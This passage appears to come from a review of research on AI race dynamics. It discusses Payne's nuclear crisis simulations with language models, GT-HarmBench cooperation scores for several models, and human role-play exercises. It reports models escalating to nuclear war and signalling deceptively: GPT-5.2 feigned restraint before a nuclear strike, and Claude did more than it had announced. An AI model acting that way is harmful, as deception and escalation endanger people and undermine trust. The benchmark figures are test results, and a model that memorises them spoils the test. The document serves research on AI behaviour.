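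The prompts also gave the leaders personalities, and one country's leader was unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. Gemini was partly repeating its instructions when it played that leader and called its own unpredictability a strategic tool. Payne points out that every model played both countries and kept its own style, and GPT-5.2 never described unpredictability as a strategy. The personality may have encouraged Gemini's behaviour but can't fully explain it.

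Four of the seven crises had deadlines, from 12 to 20 turns. The results were very different with and without them:

| Wins and losses against other models | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (a forward deployment of nuclear weapons) to 900 (between the two threats to attack cities). In one game, it appeared restrained for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the 19th, and an accident turned that campaign into all-out war.

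Game theory offers an explanation. A player in the last turn has no later punishment to fear, so a losing side has little reason to hold back. The same is true in a repeated race when AGI is close. But the crises with deadlines also had different stories from those without. One offered a prize that only the winner could have, and others involved a threatened regime or an expected nuclear attack. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. Running the same crisis with and without a deadline would separate them.

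### Did threats work?

The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the rival stepped down in the next turn after 27% of them. The rival did so after 14% or 18% of nuclear actions scored 450 or above, depending on which of the paper's counts one uses. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. But measuring the effect of a threat also requires knowing how often rivals stepped down without being threatened. The games also began with a crisis, so they can't be used to measure how often threats prevent crises.

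Claude's announcements show how a player can use a reputation. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at higher levels it usually did more than it had announced. A rival saw each announcement only after the turn was over, together with the action, so the announcement could affect how the rival behaved later but couldn't deter the rival's move in that turn.

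Payne also suggests that credibility can speed up a war. When Claude played itself, both sides found each other highly credible, and the game ended in seven turns after early nuclear use. But when GPT-5.2 played itself, both sides found each other just as credible and kept the peace for 40 turns. Credibility alone can't explain either result. The outcome also depends on what each side is credibly willing to do, but one game of each kind is too few to say more.

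With only 21 games, small differences between models could be due to chance, and no people played the same game for comparison. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario. The newer successors to Payne's three models may also behave differently.

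### GT-HarmBench

Cobben and colleagues tested 15 language models on many more problems, all much simpler. Each of the 1,535 scenarios in GT-HarmBench describes a dangerous situation in words, and the model chooses once between two actions. The scenarios include 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, 379 games of Chicken and 317 Stag Hunts. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it contributed to the outcome with the highest combined payoff for the two players.

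The average model did this in 61% of cases. In the three games most relevant to AI rivalry, cooperation is normally the correct choice, and these are some of the rates:

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |

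In the Prisoner's Dilemma, equilibrium play would give a cooperation rate of 0%, so Grok 4.1 Fast came closest to the theory and Claude 4.5 Opus was furthest from it. The benchmark treats cooperation as correct, so a model can understand the game and still score low. Cooperating leaves a player with its worst outcome if the rival defects, so always recommending it might be bad advice for a defence minister.

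GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated less in the Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though cooperation is an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated more in the Stag Hunt, as expected. The lower cooperation may be a response to the risk that the other player wouldn't cooperate, or the two models may have cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it is a familiar test of cooperation. The cooperation rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

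Of these three games, the average model cooperated most in Chicken. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each made the correct choice in 91% of those scenarios, yet neither made even a token concession in Payne's crises. Unlike the Chicken scenarios, Payne's games lasted many turns and rewarded escalation, and the models were told that weakness would be ruinous. This contrast suggests that one kind of test is not enough to describe a model as cooperative or aggressive.

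Cobben and colleagues also trace some of the failures to the order of the options in the prompts and to framing in the language of game theory. They tried changing the game, for example by adding a mediator, communication or a way to make commitments. These changes improved outcomes by up to 31%, and mediation worked best. Theory predicts that a mediator can help in a Stag Hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma the mediator would also have to change the payoffs or bind the players.

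GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios, judged whether they were realistic and fitted the intended game, and was one of the 15 models tested. As a precaution against errors, two people independently classified a sample of 30 scenarios and agreed on 26, and a mechanical check found the right ranking of payoffs in 99.7% of the whole set. Each scenario allows only one choice, so the benchmark can't show how a model would respond after a rival had cheated it.

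### Role-play exercises with people

Role-play exercises let people make moves that a payoff table leaves out. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and AI companies, and facilitators decide what follows from their actions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. It reports that races tended to be destabilising, and that international agreements and challenges to them both recurred across the games. Cybersecurity was often important, and an unexpected crisis could change the direction of a game.

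These observations fit both an assurance game and a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players sign agreements and then cheat. Without fixed payoffs, nobody can say which game the participants thought they were playing or compare their choices with an equilibrium.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises ask participants to act as senior American officials responding to an imagined AI crisis. They help identify decisions that a government hasn't prepared for. But when everyone plays the same side, the exercise can't show how two rivals would respond to each other's real choices.

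Both kinds of exercise are weaker evidence about behaviour than the race experiment. Facilitators invent events and judge results, so their beliefs about AI can shape what happens. Participants may already be interested in AI policy, they lose nothing if their country is destroyed in the game, and they may enjoy taking risks they would avoid in office. An experiment can change one feature, such as the maximum risk, and keep the rest the same. In a role-play, the players, the events and the facilitator's judgements can all change between sessions, so it is hard to tell why one group reached an agreement and another did not.
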